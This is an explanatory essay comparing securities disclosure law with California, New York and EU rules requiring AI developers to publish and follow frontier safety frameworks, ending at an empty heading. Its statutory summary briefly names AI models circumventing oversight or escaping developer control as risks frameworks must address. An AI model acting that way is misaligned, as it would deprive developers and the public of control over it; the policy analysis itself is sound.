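# Securities Disclosure Law as a Precedent for Mandatory AI Safety Frameworks

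## What securities law and AI framework laws require

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable AI models. It typically names dangerous capabilities, such as expert help with a biological weapon, and sets out the tests and safeguards that apply as models approach them. American developers at first wrote these policies voluntarily and could change them at any time. Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish and justify any material changes. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three states' laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

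Since the 1930s, US securities law has required companies that sell shares to the public to describe their business, finances and risks. Over time, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency in charge, have extended the duty to some company policies and to changes in them. Thousands of companies file under the law every year, so there is a long record of how firms respond to mandatory disclosure. AI framework laws have almost no such record yet. Researchers can look to the securities record for evidence on whether a legal duty to disclose makes firms keep their public commitments, dilute them into wording too vague to break, or drop them.

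### Securities disclosure

The Securities Act of 1933 bars a company from selling securities to the public until it has registered the offering with the SEC, unless an exemption applies. A company selling shares to the public for the first time usually files Form S-1, whose main part is the prospectus. SEC staff read the draft and send written comments, the company answers and amends, and sales can begin only when the registration takes effect. The staff check whether the disclosure is complete and clear, not whether the shares are a good investment, so a company with a bad business may go public as long as it describes that business accurately.

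A public company reports under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Its annual report, Form 10-K, contains audited accounts, a description of the business, management's discussion of the results, and a risk factors section that lists what could harm the investment. The chief executive and chief financial officer each personally certify the report. The company must file a new 10-K every year even if nothing has changed, so anyone can compare the wording with the previous year's and see what is different.

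Companies must report certain events on Form 8-K without waiting for the annual report. The fixed list includes a major new contract, a bankruptcy, a change of auditor, the departure of a top executive, and amendments to or waivers of the company's code of ethics for senior officers. For most events on the list, the company has four business days to file. For cyberattacks, the four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, which may be well after the attack. American law contains no general duty to announce every important fact as it arises, so a company may often stay silent about matters outside the listed events and its scheduled reports.

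Disclosure duties in securities law depend largely on whether a fact is "material". The Supreme Court gave the word its modern meaning in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). A shareholder had complained that a proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before a vote, left out facts about how much control the proposed buyer already had over the company. The appeals court had asked whether a reasonable shareholder *might* consider such facts important. The Supreme Court thought this bar was too low, since companies afraid of being sued would bury their shareholders in trivia. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the missing fact must be one that would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

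*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended that test to securities fraud and addressed how it applies to events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. Shareholders who sold before the merger announcement sued. The company argued that talks become material only once the parties have agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude for the company, weighed together. A merger is about as large an event as a small company can face, so talks may be material even when a merger is fairly unlikely.

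*Basic* weighs the probability of an event and its magnitude for the company and its investors. A catastrophe caused by an AI model looks like an extreme case, with a low probability and an enormous magnitude, but most of the damage would fall on people who own no shares in the company. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. A reasonable investor could therefore find a risk only moderately important even if the public would find it intolerable.

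Liability for false statements comes mainly from two provisions. Section 11 of the 1933 Act lets buyers sue over a material misstatement or omission in a registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them, and the company itself has very few defenses. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the 1934 Act, covers any statement made in connection with trading, including press releases and interviews. It is harder to use because a private plaintiff must show a material falsehood or misleading half-truth, an intent to deceive (most courts accept recklessness), reliance on the statement, and a resulting loss. A statutory safe harbor also shields many forward-looking statements from private suits.

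Both the SEC and private investors can enforce disclosure law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires SEC staff to review each listed company's filings at least once every three years, and the SEC later publishes its comment letters and the company's replies. The agency can also sue for penalties and seek to bar individuals from running public companies. Private investors can sue too, usually as a class. *Basic* made those class actions practical by allowing investors to presume reliance. The Court reasoned that the price in an efficient market already reflects public statements, so a shareholder who never read a false denial still traded at a price it had distorted.

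Securities law mostly does not require a company to follow its own policies. If a firm publishes a safety policy and then departs from it, investors have a claim only if they can show that some statement was false or misleading and mattered to them as investors.

### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The details below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text in a database of AI laws.

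The law defines two tiers of developer and requires only "large frontier developers" to have a framework. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

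The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or escape from the control of its developer or user. Loss in the value of equity does not count as property damage, so the definition excludes a collapse in the developer's share price, the central injury in securities law.

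The developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten matters. Several concern the models: the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the review of both before the developer deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, and the risks of that internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Others concern the organization, such as its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could run), its response to safety incidents, and its internal governance. The developer must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards, and how it revisits and updates the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update.

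The statute lists these topics but leaves the answers to the developer. It sets no capability threshold of its own, prescribes no particular test, and does not require a developer to promise that it will ever halt a release. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called the approach "very light-touch" and said it relies on transparency to ensure safety. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own risk practices and gives public bodies the means to check their claims.

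California's law is otherwise light-touch, but it requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, and failing to comply with the framework is itself a violation. The company writes the framework, so its wording determines what the state can enforce. If the framework promises outside testing before every major release, skipping the tests breaks the law even if nobody was deceived or harmed. If it promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate, skipping the tests probably doesn't break the law.

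The company can also rewrite it. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review that ends in no change satisfies the law. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. That single sentence is the whole of the rule on changes, and it leaves a good deal open:

- The statute does not define "material modification". Securities law measures materiality by what a reasonable investor would want to know, whereas SB 53 borrows the adjective without naming anyone to whom the change must matter. A court could choose users, regulators or the general public, and might get different answers.
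- The statute sets no standard for the justification. Competitive pressure would seem to qualify as a reason, and no official has to accept it.
- Nothing requires advance notice. On a natural reading the 30 days run from the change, so a weaker rule could govern the company's decisions for several weeks before the public sees it.
- The developer need not publish a comparison with the old text or keep the old text online.

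A developer may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their implementation of, or compliance with, their frameworks. The ban does not apply to a statement that was "made in good faith and was ...". A statement must meet both conditions, so the exception does not protect an honest but careless one. This makes the California rule stricter on its face than Rule 10b-5, which requires a plaintiff to prove intent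 or recklessness. The exception covers only statements, so it does not excuse a developer that breaks its framework by an honest mistake.

Besides the framework, a large developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, by default every three months. It must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovery, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The law protects employees who work on these risks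 from retaliation if they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities, or superiors with power to act.

The penalties are modest relative to the companies' revenues. A large developer that breaks its framework, fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited statement or fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company in the tier, with annual revenues just above $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so it is not yet clear whether ignoring a commitment for a year is one violation or hundreds.

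The text of the law may change. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks more tightly.

### New York and the European Union

New York's law follows California's closely, often word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same duty to comply, the same annual review and the same 30-day rule for a material modification. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California's law requires it to describe only the developer's approach. Developers have 72 hours to report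 a safety incident, and penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. That office could presumably define a material modification or require developers to send it their frameworks directly. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power. The RAISE Act expressly creates no private right to sue.

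The European Union has a binding statute, the AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice that shows developers one way to comply with it. Signatories to the code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and xAI signed only that chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chapter's update rules, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, are stricter than the American ones. Every update, material or not, needs a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, with a version number and a date. Signatories must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think that its adequacy, or their adherence to it, has been materially undermined. The reassessment must record any instances of non-adherence and the reasons for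 them. Updates must also keep the framework "at least state-of-the-art", a requirement California does not have. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of internal approval. They must publish only a summarized version, and only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks.

The European regulator also has larger sanctions. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, require mitigations and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The fines apply to breaches of the AI Act's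 obligations, since the Code is voluntary. The AI Office uses technical talks with developers as its first tool. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Where the two bodies of law match

A California developer that regrets a commitment can lawfully soften or delete it and publish the new text with a justification. It need not justify a change it judges immaterial. But it may not leave the commitment in place and ignore it. Under securities law, by contrast, a public company can often lawfully ignore a published policy, but a misleading statement about that policy can bring a suit from every investor who traded on the distorted price. The table sets each AI duty beside its nearest securities counterpart. The AI duties are California's unless marked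 otherwise.

| AI duty | Nearest securities counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier safety framework | Form S-1 before a first public sale of shares; Form 10-K every year after | SEC staff review filings and auditors check the accounts; SB 53 provides for no routine review of the framework |
| Comply with the framework | No general counterpart | A securities claim needs a false or misleading statement; under SB 53 the breach is enough |
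| Review the framework once a year | Annual Form 10-K | A 10-K is a new document each year; the review may end with no change and no new text |
| Publish and justify a material modification within 30 days | Form 8-K within four business days, in particular its item on codes of ethics | The 8-K lists its triggering events; SB 53 leaves "material modification" undefined |
| Attach a changelog to every update (EU Code) | None; readers compare successive filings themselves | The company has to explain even minor changes, though mainly to the regulator |
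| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Prospectus with each public offering | Deployment of a model triggers the first, a sale of securities the second |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days (72 hours in New York) | Form 8-K for a material cyberattack | The 8-K is public; the incident report goes to a state office and is exempt from public records law |
| Explain redactions and keep the full text for five years | SEC rules that let companies redact certain terms from the contracts they file | SEC staff can ask for the unredacted contract as part of their review; SB 53 sets up no such review |
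| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance | Rule 10b-5; Section 11 for registration statements | SB 53 excuses statements that were both honest and reasonable; Rule 10b-5 requires proof of intent or recklessness; Section 11 requires neither |
| Pay up to $1 million per violation, in a suit by the attorney general | SEC penalties and private class actions | Investors can recover their losses; SB 53 gives the public no suit for a broken framework |

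## What theory says a disclosure duty needs in order to work

A law that makes a company publish something affects its conduct only if somebody reads the document and acts on it, and the company cares how they respond. Economists and lawyers have studied for decades when these conditions hold, and one of their earliest results seems to imply that disclosure laws are unnecessary.

### Unraveling

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, the economist Sanford Grossman (1981) asked how much a seller would reveal if no law required disclosure. In his example, a seller has closed boxes that can each hold from zero to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller can't lie about the number, because a buyer can count the apples afterwards and hold the seller to the label. But the seller can leave the box unlabeled or print something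 true but vague, such as "at least three apples".

Suppose buyers treat an unlabeled box as average and pay for 50 apples. Every seller with more than 50 then gains by printing the true number. Only boxes with 50 or fewer stay unlabeled, so buyers cut their offer to about 25, and sellers with more than 25 start labeling too. This continues until buyers assume that an unlabeled box is empty. Buyers also assume the worst about vague labels. They conclude that a box marked "at least six" holds exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have printed "at least seven". Economists call this process unraveling. It doesn't require competition. In Grossman's proof, even a monopolist that sells to each customer only once tells them everything.

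Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them. The salesman discloses everything because the buyer assumes the worst about anything left out.

If AI developers faced readers like these, a ban on lying would be enough. Readers would assume that a developer with no published safety framework had no safeguards. Customers would take "we will consider outside testing where appropriate" to mean that the company does not plan any. But this result depends on assumptions that often fail.

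One requirement is that buyers can easily check a seller's claims. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify because nobody knows what "best" means. A developer's claim to have industry-leading safeguards is unverifiable for the same reason.

Readers must also know that the company has the information. Dye (2017) points out in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* that the logic fails when a seller may have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. A developer that says nothing about whether its model could help build a weapon may be hiding a bad result or may never have run the test. If readers can't tell which, a developer that fears a bad result has a reason not to run the test.

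Disclosure also depends on how much the reader can absorb. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can in effect verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know", and he calls this assumption extreme. He also finds that when a buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts, the salesman reports that many and picks the most favorable ones. A long safety report leaves plenty of room for this kind of selection.

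Sellers also don't behave quite as the theory predicts. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), Columbia Law School's blog on corporate law, cites studies in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, mid-ranked schools were the most likely to, and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. If the best sellers sometimes stay silent, readers can't safely treat silence as a sign of poor quality.

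Grossman also worried that a disclosure law could make companies' disclosures less informative. Securities law requires a company issuing new shares to disclose every material fact. If something goes wrong, buyers can sue and search the company's records for a fact it left out. A company that expects this discloses so much irrelevant information in advance that buyers can't tell from the filing whether the company is any good. Grossman thought buyers would be better off without such a law where disclosure is costless, but he urged "extreme caution" in extending this conclusion to cases where it isn't. SB 53 puts less pressure on developers to disclose too much, since it lists ten topics and gives the public no right to sue.

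### Cheap talk

Much of what an AI developer writes about safety is judgment that outsiders can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies what happens when talk is free, nobody can verify it, and the speaker wants something slightly different from what the listener wants. Economists call this cheap talk. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives a simple version, which applies to AI as follows.

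Suppose the quality of a developer's safeguards is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows this number, but the public does not and must decide how much to trust the developer, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The public wants its trust to equal the quality of the safeguards, while the developer wants the public's trust to be 0.1 higher than that. Both therefore agree that better safeguards merit more trust and disagree only about the level.

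Exact reports can't stay credible here. If the public believed them, a developer with safeguards of 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the trust it wants. The public would expect this and stop believing exact reports. At the other extreme, the developer might report the same thing whatever the truth, and the public might ignore the report. This outcome, which the lecture calls "babbling", is always possible.

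A cruder vocabulary does better than either. Suppose the developer has only two messages, "adequate" for anything below 0.3 and "strong" for anything above. The public assumes the middle of the range it hears, so it gives trust of 0.15 to "adequate" and 0.65 to "strong". A developer exactly at 0.3 would like trust of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference. Developers below 0.3 prefer "adequate" and those above prefer "strong", so nobody gains by lying and the public can believe both messages. A third message would be credible only if the developer wanted less than about 0.08 of extra trust. If it wanted 0.25 or more, only babbling would be possible.

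Crawford and Sobel proved the general result: the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the messages can carry more information as the two sides' interests converge. Vague language may therefore be honest. It results from the conflict of interest, so a regulator can't cure it by asking for clearer drafting. There has to be a penalty for precise claims that are false. SB 53's ban on materially false statements may provide one for claims that someone can check, which moves them closer to the apple labels, but it adds no penalty for vague claims.

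### The action cycle and the case against mandated disclosure

Both models assume readers who draw shrewd conclusions and act on them. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure policies to see whether real readers do. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that public disclosures are often ineffective or even counterproductive, because the information is poor or because companies find loopholes. Fung, Graham and Weil describe successful disclosure as an "action cycle", in which readers take in the information and change what they do, and the company notices and changes its own conduct in the direction the policy intended.

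A hygiene grade in a restaurant window fits the cycle well. Diners see it while choosing where to eat, some go elsewhere, and the owner loses business until the kitchen is clean. The same grade in a county archive would change nothing, because no diner would look it up. The last step, the company's response, can also go wrong. Shen and colleagues give the example of sesame, which food makers must declare as an allergen. More products now list it, because a company runs little risk by declaring sesame that isn't there, and the labels have become less useful to people with allergies.

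Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, go further and reject mandated disclosure as a general technique. They argue that most people can neither understand nor use the flood of information, so better forms won't make disclosure work. Lawmakers like disclosure mandates because each new one looks cheap and harmless on its own, but the same reader has to deal with all of them. For federal home loans, for example, Shen and colleagues count 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and have not curbed predatory lending.

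A disclosure can work even if most people never read it. Someone competent can read it for them, and Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits. Securities law already works this way. Few small shareholders open a Form 10-K, but analysts do, and their trades move the price that everybody pays. A company may also fix a problem before it has to report it, whether or not anyone would have read the report. Researchers have looked for this effect in mine-safety and emissions data. An unread document can also become useful later. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that SB 53's disclosures leave a written record for regulators if a developer's safety claims turn out to be incomplete or misleading.

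These replies weaken the criticism without refuting it. They move the burden from the general public to a small group of experts, who still need the skill to understand the document, a reason to read it, and some way to make the company care.

### Keeping a pledge, ignoring it or diluting it

Unraveling and cheap talk concern facts a company already knows, but a safety framework consists mostly of promises, and the developer chooses how strong to make them. An example with invented numbers shows how a disclosure duty can affect that choice.

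A firm can make a strong pledge, such as outside testing before every major release, or a vague one. The strong pledge is worth 8 to the firm in goodwill and the vague one 5. If the firm breaks the strong pledge and the public finds out, the firm loses 50. The chance that it breaks the strong pledge is 20 percent, or 2 percent if it spends an amount *c* on compliance. The vague pledge is too loose to break. A disclosure duty raises the chance that the public learns of a breach from 10 percent to 100 percent.

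| The firm's choice | Payoff without a duty | Payoff with a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Strong pledge, no spending on compliance | 8 − (0.2 × 0.1 × 50) = 7 | 8 − (0.2 × 50) = −2 |
| Strong pledge, spending on compliance | 8 − *c* − (0.02 × 0.1 × 50) = 7.9 − *c* | 8 − *c* − (0.02 × 50) = 7 − *c* |
| Vague pledge | 5 | 5 |

Suppose first that compliance is cheap, with *c* = 1. Without a duty, the firm does best by making the strong pledge and neglecting it, which yields 7, against 6.9 for keeping it and 5 for making the vague pledge. With the duty, neglect would be ruinous, so the firm makes the strong pledge and spends the money to keep it, which yields 6, against 5 for the vague pledge.

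If compliance is expensive, with *c* = 3, the firm again makes a strong pledge and neglects it when there is no duty. Under the duty, keeping that pledge is worth only 4, so the firm switches to the vague pledge, which is worth 5. The firm's choice changes at *c* = 2. The same law therefore makes the firm keep its cheap promises and replace its expensive ones with vague ones. Researchers have looked for this effect in corporate codes of ethics.

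Diluting the pledge does not make the firm in this example behave any worse, because it spent nothing on compliance even when the pledge was strong. The public loses a false assurance, but it also loses a promise to which it might have held the firm.

The outcome depends on three numbers that the law affects only in part:

- **How often breaches surface.** If the duty raised the odds from 10 to only 20 percent, the firm would still keep the cheap pledge. But it would leave the expensive one in place and go on neglecting it, since neglect would pay 6. A half-enforced duty can preserve strong wording that means little.
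- **How much exposure hurts.** If the firm lost 5 instead of 50, certain exposure would cost it no more on average than a 10 percent risk did before, and it would neglect both pledges.
- **What a vague pledge is worth.** If readers were as skeptical as Grossman's apple buyers and valued the vague pledge at only 3, the firm would keep even the expensive promise, because 4 beats 3.

### Who reads a framework, and what a weak one costs

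The people who read, check and enforce securities filings differ from those who do so for AI frameworks. The table compares a US public company with a large developer under SB 53.

| Condition | Securities filings | Frameworks under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Analysts, fund managers, lenders, journalists | Researchers, nonprofits, journalists, rival developers |
| Cost of weak content | Lower share price, dearer borrowing | No price tied to the framework; possible loss of customers or staff |
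| Comparability | Fixed items and common accounting rules | Ten topics, with format and thresholds left to the developer |
| Auditors | Outside accountants, for the financial statements | None required |
| Reviewers of the text | SEC staff, at least once every three years | None assigned |
| Plaintiffs | The SEC and investors, often as a class | The attorney general |

The complaint about overloaded readers has little force for AI safety frameworks. So few companies fall under the law that a handful of specialists can read every framework closely, which nobody could do for food labels or privacy policies. Researchers already read the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses developers on passages quoted from their own documents, and *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure changes that developers did not disclose.

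It is less clear that reading disclosures changes anything. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "transparency washing" for a pursuit of transparency that brings no substantive change. The governor commissioned the report after vetoing SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of SB 53. The report recommends making disclosures public, so that governments, the media, civil society and academics can use them together under clear standards. It also recommends a concrete plan for analyzing the information and basing later decisions on it. SB 53 makes frameworks public, but it sets no standard for judging them and doesn't say what should happen if one is poor.

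Securities law can rely on the share price to penalize weaknesses that a filing reveals. An investor who spots one can sell, other investors follow, and executives who own shares lose money. AI frameworks have no close equivalent, and this is where they fit the theory worst. Grossman's buyers pay less for a half-empty box of apples because they get fewer apples. A company that buys an AI coding assistant bears almost none of the risk that the same model will help a stranger build a weapon, so it has little reason to pay less when the safety framework is weak. The California Report concedes that individuals can't meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society. Some developers belong to listed companies, such as Alphabet, but those companies' share prices also reflect everything else they do.

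Bommasani and colleagues are more hopeful about competition. They argue that once safety measures are public and verified, any company that falls short will stand out, and developers will enter a "race to the top". They want third-party verification as well as disclosure for this, but SB 53 mandates only disclosure. Customers would also need a better option. Shen and colleagues argue that disclosing a questionable training data practice gives customers no alternative if every good model relies on it.

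Insurers and lenders might supply some of the missing pressure. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes research on nuclear power in which insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judged operators on the quality of their governance, not just on compliance. An insurer that charged companies more if their frameworks were vague would make vagueness less valuable to them, as skeptical readers do in the numerical example. For this to work, the insurer must be liable for a meaningful share of the damage.

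Disclosures are hard to compare when they aren't standardized. In its findings for SB 53, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), the California legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the operative text made reporting mandatory without standardizing it. One developer may define a dangerous capability by a test score and another by expert judgment, and a reader can't easily tell which is stricter. Shen and colleagues raise the same objection to AB 2013, a separate California law on training data, and note that critics called the state's unstandardized privacy disclosures "functionally useless". They prefer the European approach to training data, in which the Commission gives developers a template.

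### Who checks the text, and who can go to court

Outside accountants audit a public company's financial statements but not most of the prose around them, so even under securities law a company's description of its safety policies goes largely unaudited. SB 53 requires no audit, and a developer may use outside assessors sparingly. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check its account.

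Food labels suggest how much verification matters. Shen and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994 and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later abandoned random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Vitamin content is a simple fact that a laboratory can test. An auditor could also check fairly easily whether an AI developer ran the tests it promised. Judging whether those tests were good enough to catch a dangerous capability is much harder, and SB 53 gives auditors no benchmark for it.

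Review by officials is a weaker but useful check. SEC staff do not verify a company's claims on site, but they can send comment letters pressing it to explain vague or inconsistent passages. No California office has that job under SB 53, though New York's new AI office could take it on.

Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* bases its case against SB 53 on these gaps. The law requires developers to say what they are doing, but not to prove that it works. It doesn't define an adequate risk assessment or stop a company from releasing a model that fails the company's own tests, whereas SB 1047 would have barred some releases. The post argues that disclosure disciplines companies only when lawmakers add performance standards and real enforcement, and cites the 2008 financial crisis as evidence that financial disclosure was not enough. A companion piece, *California’s “Transparency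 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, adds that the law doesn't require independent audits or create a dedicated regulator, and concludes that it provides merely "disclosure of intentions".

The critique is right about adequacy and verification, but "disclosure of intentions" understates what the statute requires. The post lists three principal obligations (describing the use of standards, publishing reports and reporting incidents) and leaves out the duty to comply with the framework. If a developer's framework promises not to release a model that fails a given test, that duty prohibits the release, at least until the developer rewrites the promise. The 2008 example shows that disclosure did not prevent a disaster, but it does not show whether banks would have behaved worse without disclosure.

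Enforcement is left to the attorney general, and the Stanford post predicts that AI cases will compete for that office's attention with consumer protection, antitrust, civil rights and much else. Under securities law, investors can sue as well as the SEC. If the SEC misses a false statement, thousands of investors have a financial reason to find it, and lawyers will bring the case for a share of the recovery. Nobody has a similar reason to look for breaches of an AI framework. Employees may know of a breach, and SB 53 protects some who report it, but the attorney general must still decide to act.

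Grossman's work on warranties suggests a stronger remedy. When buyers can't judge a product's quality but can see when it breaks, the seller can promise to pay for the breakdown. A full warranty covers the buyer's whole loss, and a seller who refuses to give one reveals doubts about the product. SB 53's penalties fall far short of a full warranty. The maximum for one violation is a thousandth of the minimum property damage that the law counts as catastrophic.

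Victims might still sue under ordinary negligence law. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already matter in such suits, because American courts ask what a reasonable company would have done, even if the whole industry did less. They cite a 1932 case over a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court compared the price of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo and found the owner at fault. A victim's lawyer could similarly argue that a developer fell below the standard in its own framework, or in a competitor's. But a suit like this can begin only after someone has been harmed. The risk of being sued also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, since a precise promise is easier to use against the company in court.

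## Court rulings on company codes, safety claims and outdated statements

American investors have sued over broken corporate promises for decades, so securities lawyers have a fairly good idea of which statements courts will hold a company to. Most of the rulings come early, when the company asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes that the investors' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to fraud. Investors who get past this stage haven't won yet, but many companies then settle to avoid having to hand over internal documents and go to trial.

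Companies often argue that a challenged statement was puffery, meaning too vague or aspirational for anyone to rely on. Codes of conduct are the classic example.

### Codes of conduct

Hewlett-Packard strengthened its ethics code after a 2006 scandal over its hiring of detectives to spy on directors, employees and journalists. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly promoted the new code. In 2010 Hurd resigned after an internal investigation found that he had broken the code by filing false expense reports. A pension fund sued, arguing that HP had misled investors by advertising high ethical standards while Hurd was ignoring them.

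In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected the claim. It called a code of conduct "inherently aspirational". HP's code set out how its people ought to behave and did not imply that they always did. Otherwise, the court reasoned, almost any misconduct at a company with a code would become securities fraud. The court also noted that SEC rules require companies to publish their ethics standards, and it doubted that HP's compliance could have affected anyone's decision to buy shares.

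*Misrepresentations About Company Ethics Policies Should Be Actionable*, an article from Pomerantz, a law firm that represents investors, objects that serious ethical lapses have caused many of the best-known corporate scandals, so a company that lies to investors about following its own standards should be liable. That is a good argument against a company that claims to be following its code, but HP had mostly urged people to follow its code.

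The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, went further two years later in a case against Cigna, a health insurer that had bought a company that ran Medicare plans. In its 2013 annual report, Cigna wrote that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements" and that it expected to keep devoting "significant resources" to compliance. Its ethics pamphlet told staff they had a responsibility to act with integrity in everything they did. From April 2014 through December 2015, the Medicare regulator sent Cigna more than 75 notices of compliance failures, and in January 2016 it barred the company from enrolling new members. Cigna's shares fell and investors sued.

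In *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019), Judge Cabranes called the case "a creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud" and the ethics pamphlet "a textbook example of 'puffery'". He also thought that no reasonable investor would read the annual reports as a promise that Cigna was obeying the rules, since the company had surrounded each statement with warnings about how numerous and complex the rules were. Cigna dropped the sentence about established policies from its next annual report while the notices were arriving. The investors pointed to the deletion, but Cabranes attributed it to growing uncertainty about health care law.

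Cabranes contrasted Cigna with Jinkosolar, a Chinese solar panel maker that had lost in the same court in 2014. In its prospectus, Jinkosolar had described its pollution-control equipment and said that environmental teams were on duty at its factories 24 hours a day and that the authorities had never penalized it. Investors alleged that the equipment was failing and that the company knew. The court let them sue because readers would conclude from these details that the company was taking reasonably effective steps against pollution.

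Some lawsuits over codes of conduct do survive, though. Signet, a jewelry retailer, was accused of letting managers sexually harass female employees and trade promotions for sex. According to A&O Shearman's *Southern District of New York Denies Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings*, investors sued over a code in which the company claimed to make employment decisions solely on merit and to discipline employees for misconduct. Signet argued that *Cigna* ruled out the claim, but the judge disagreed and let it continue. A statement that decisions are made "solely" on merit is a factual claim, and it is false if managers trade promotions for sex. Signet later settled this claim and others about its customer loans for $240 million. The lawyers Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen report that other federal courts have also let investors sue over statements in codes of conduct since *Cigna*, including some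 that lawyers would normally regard as puffery.

### Safety claims before disasters

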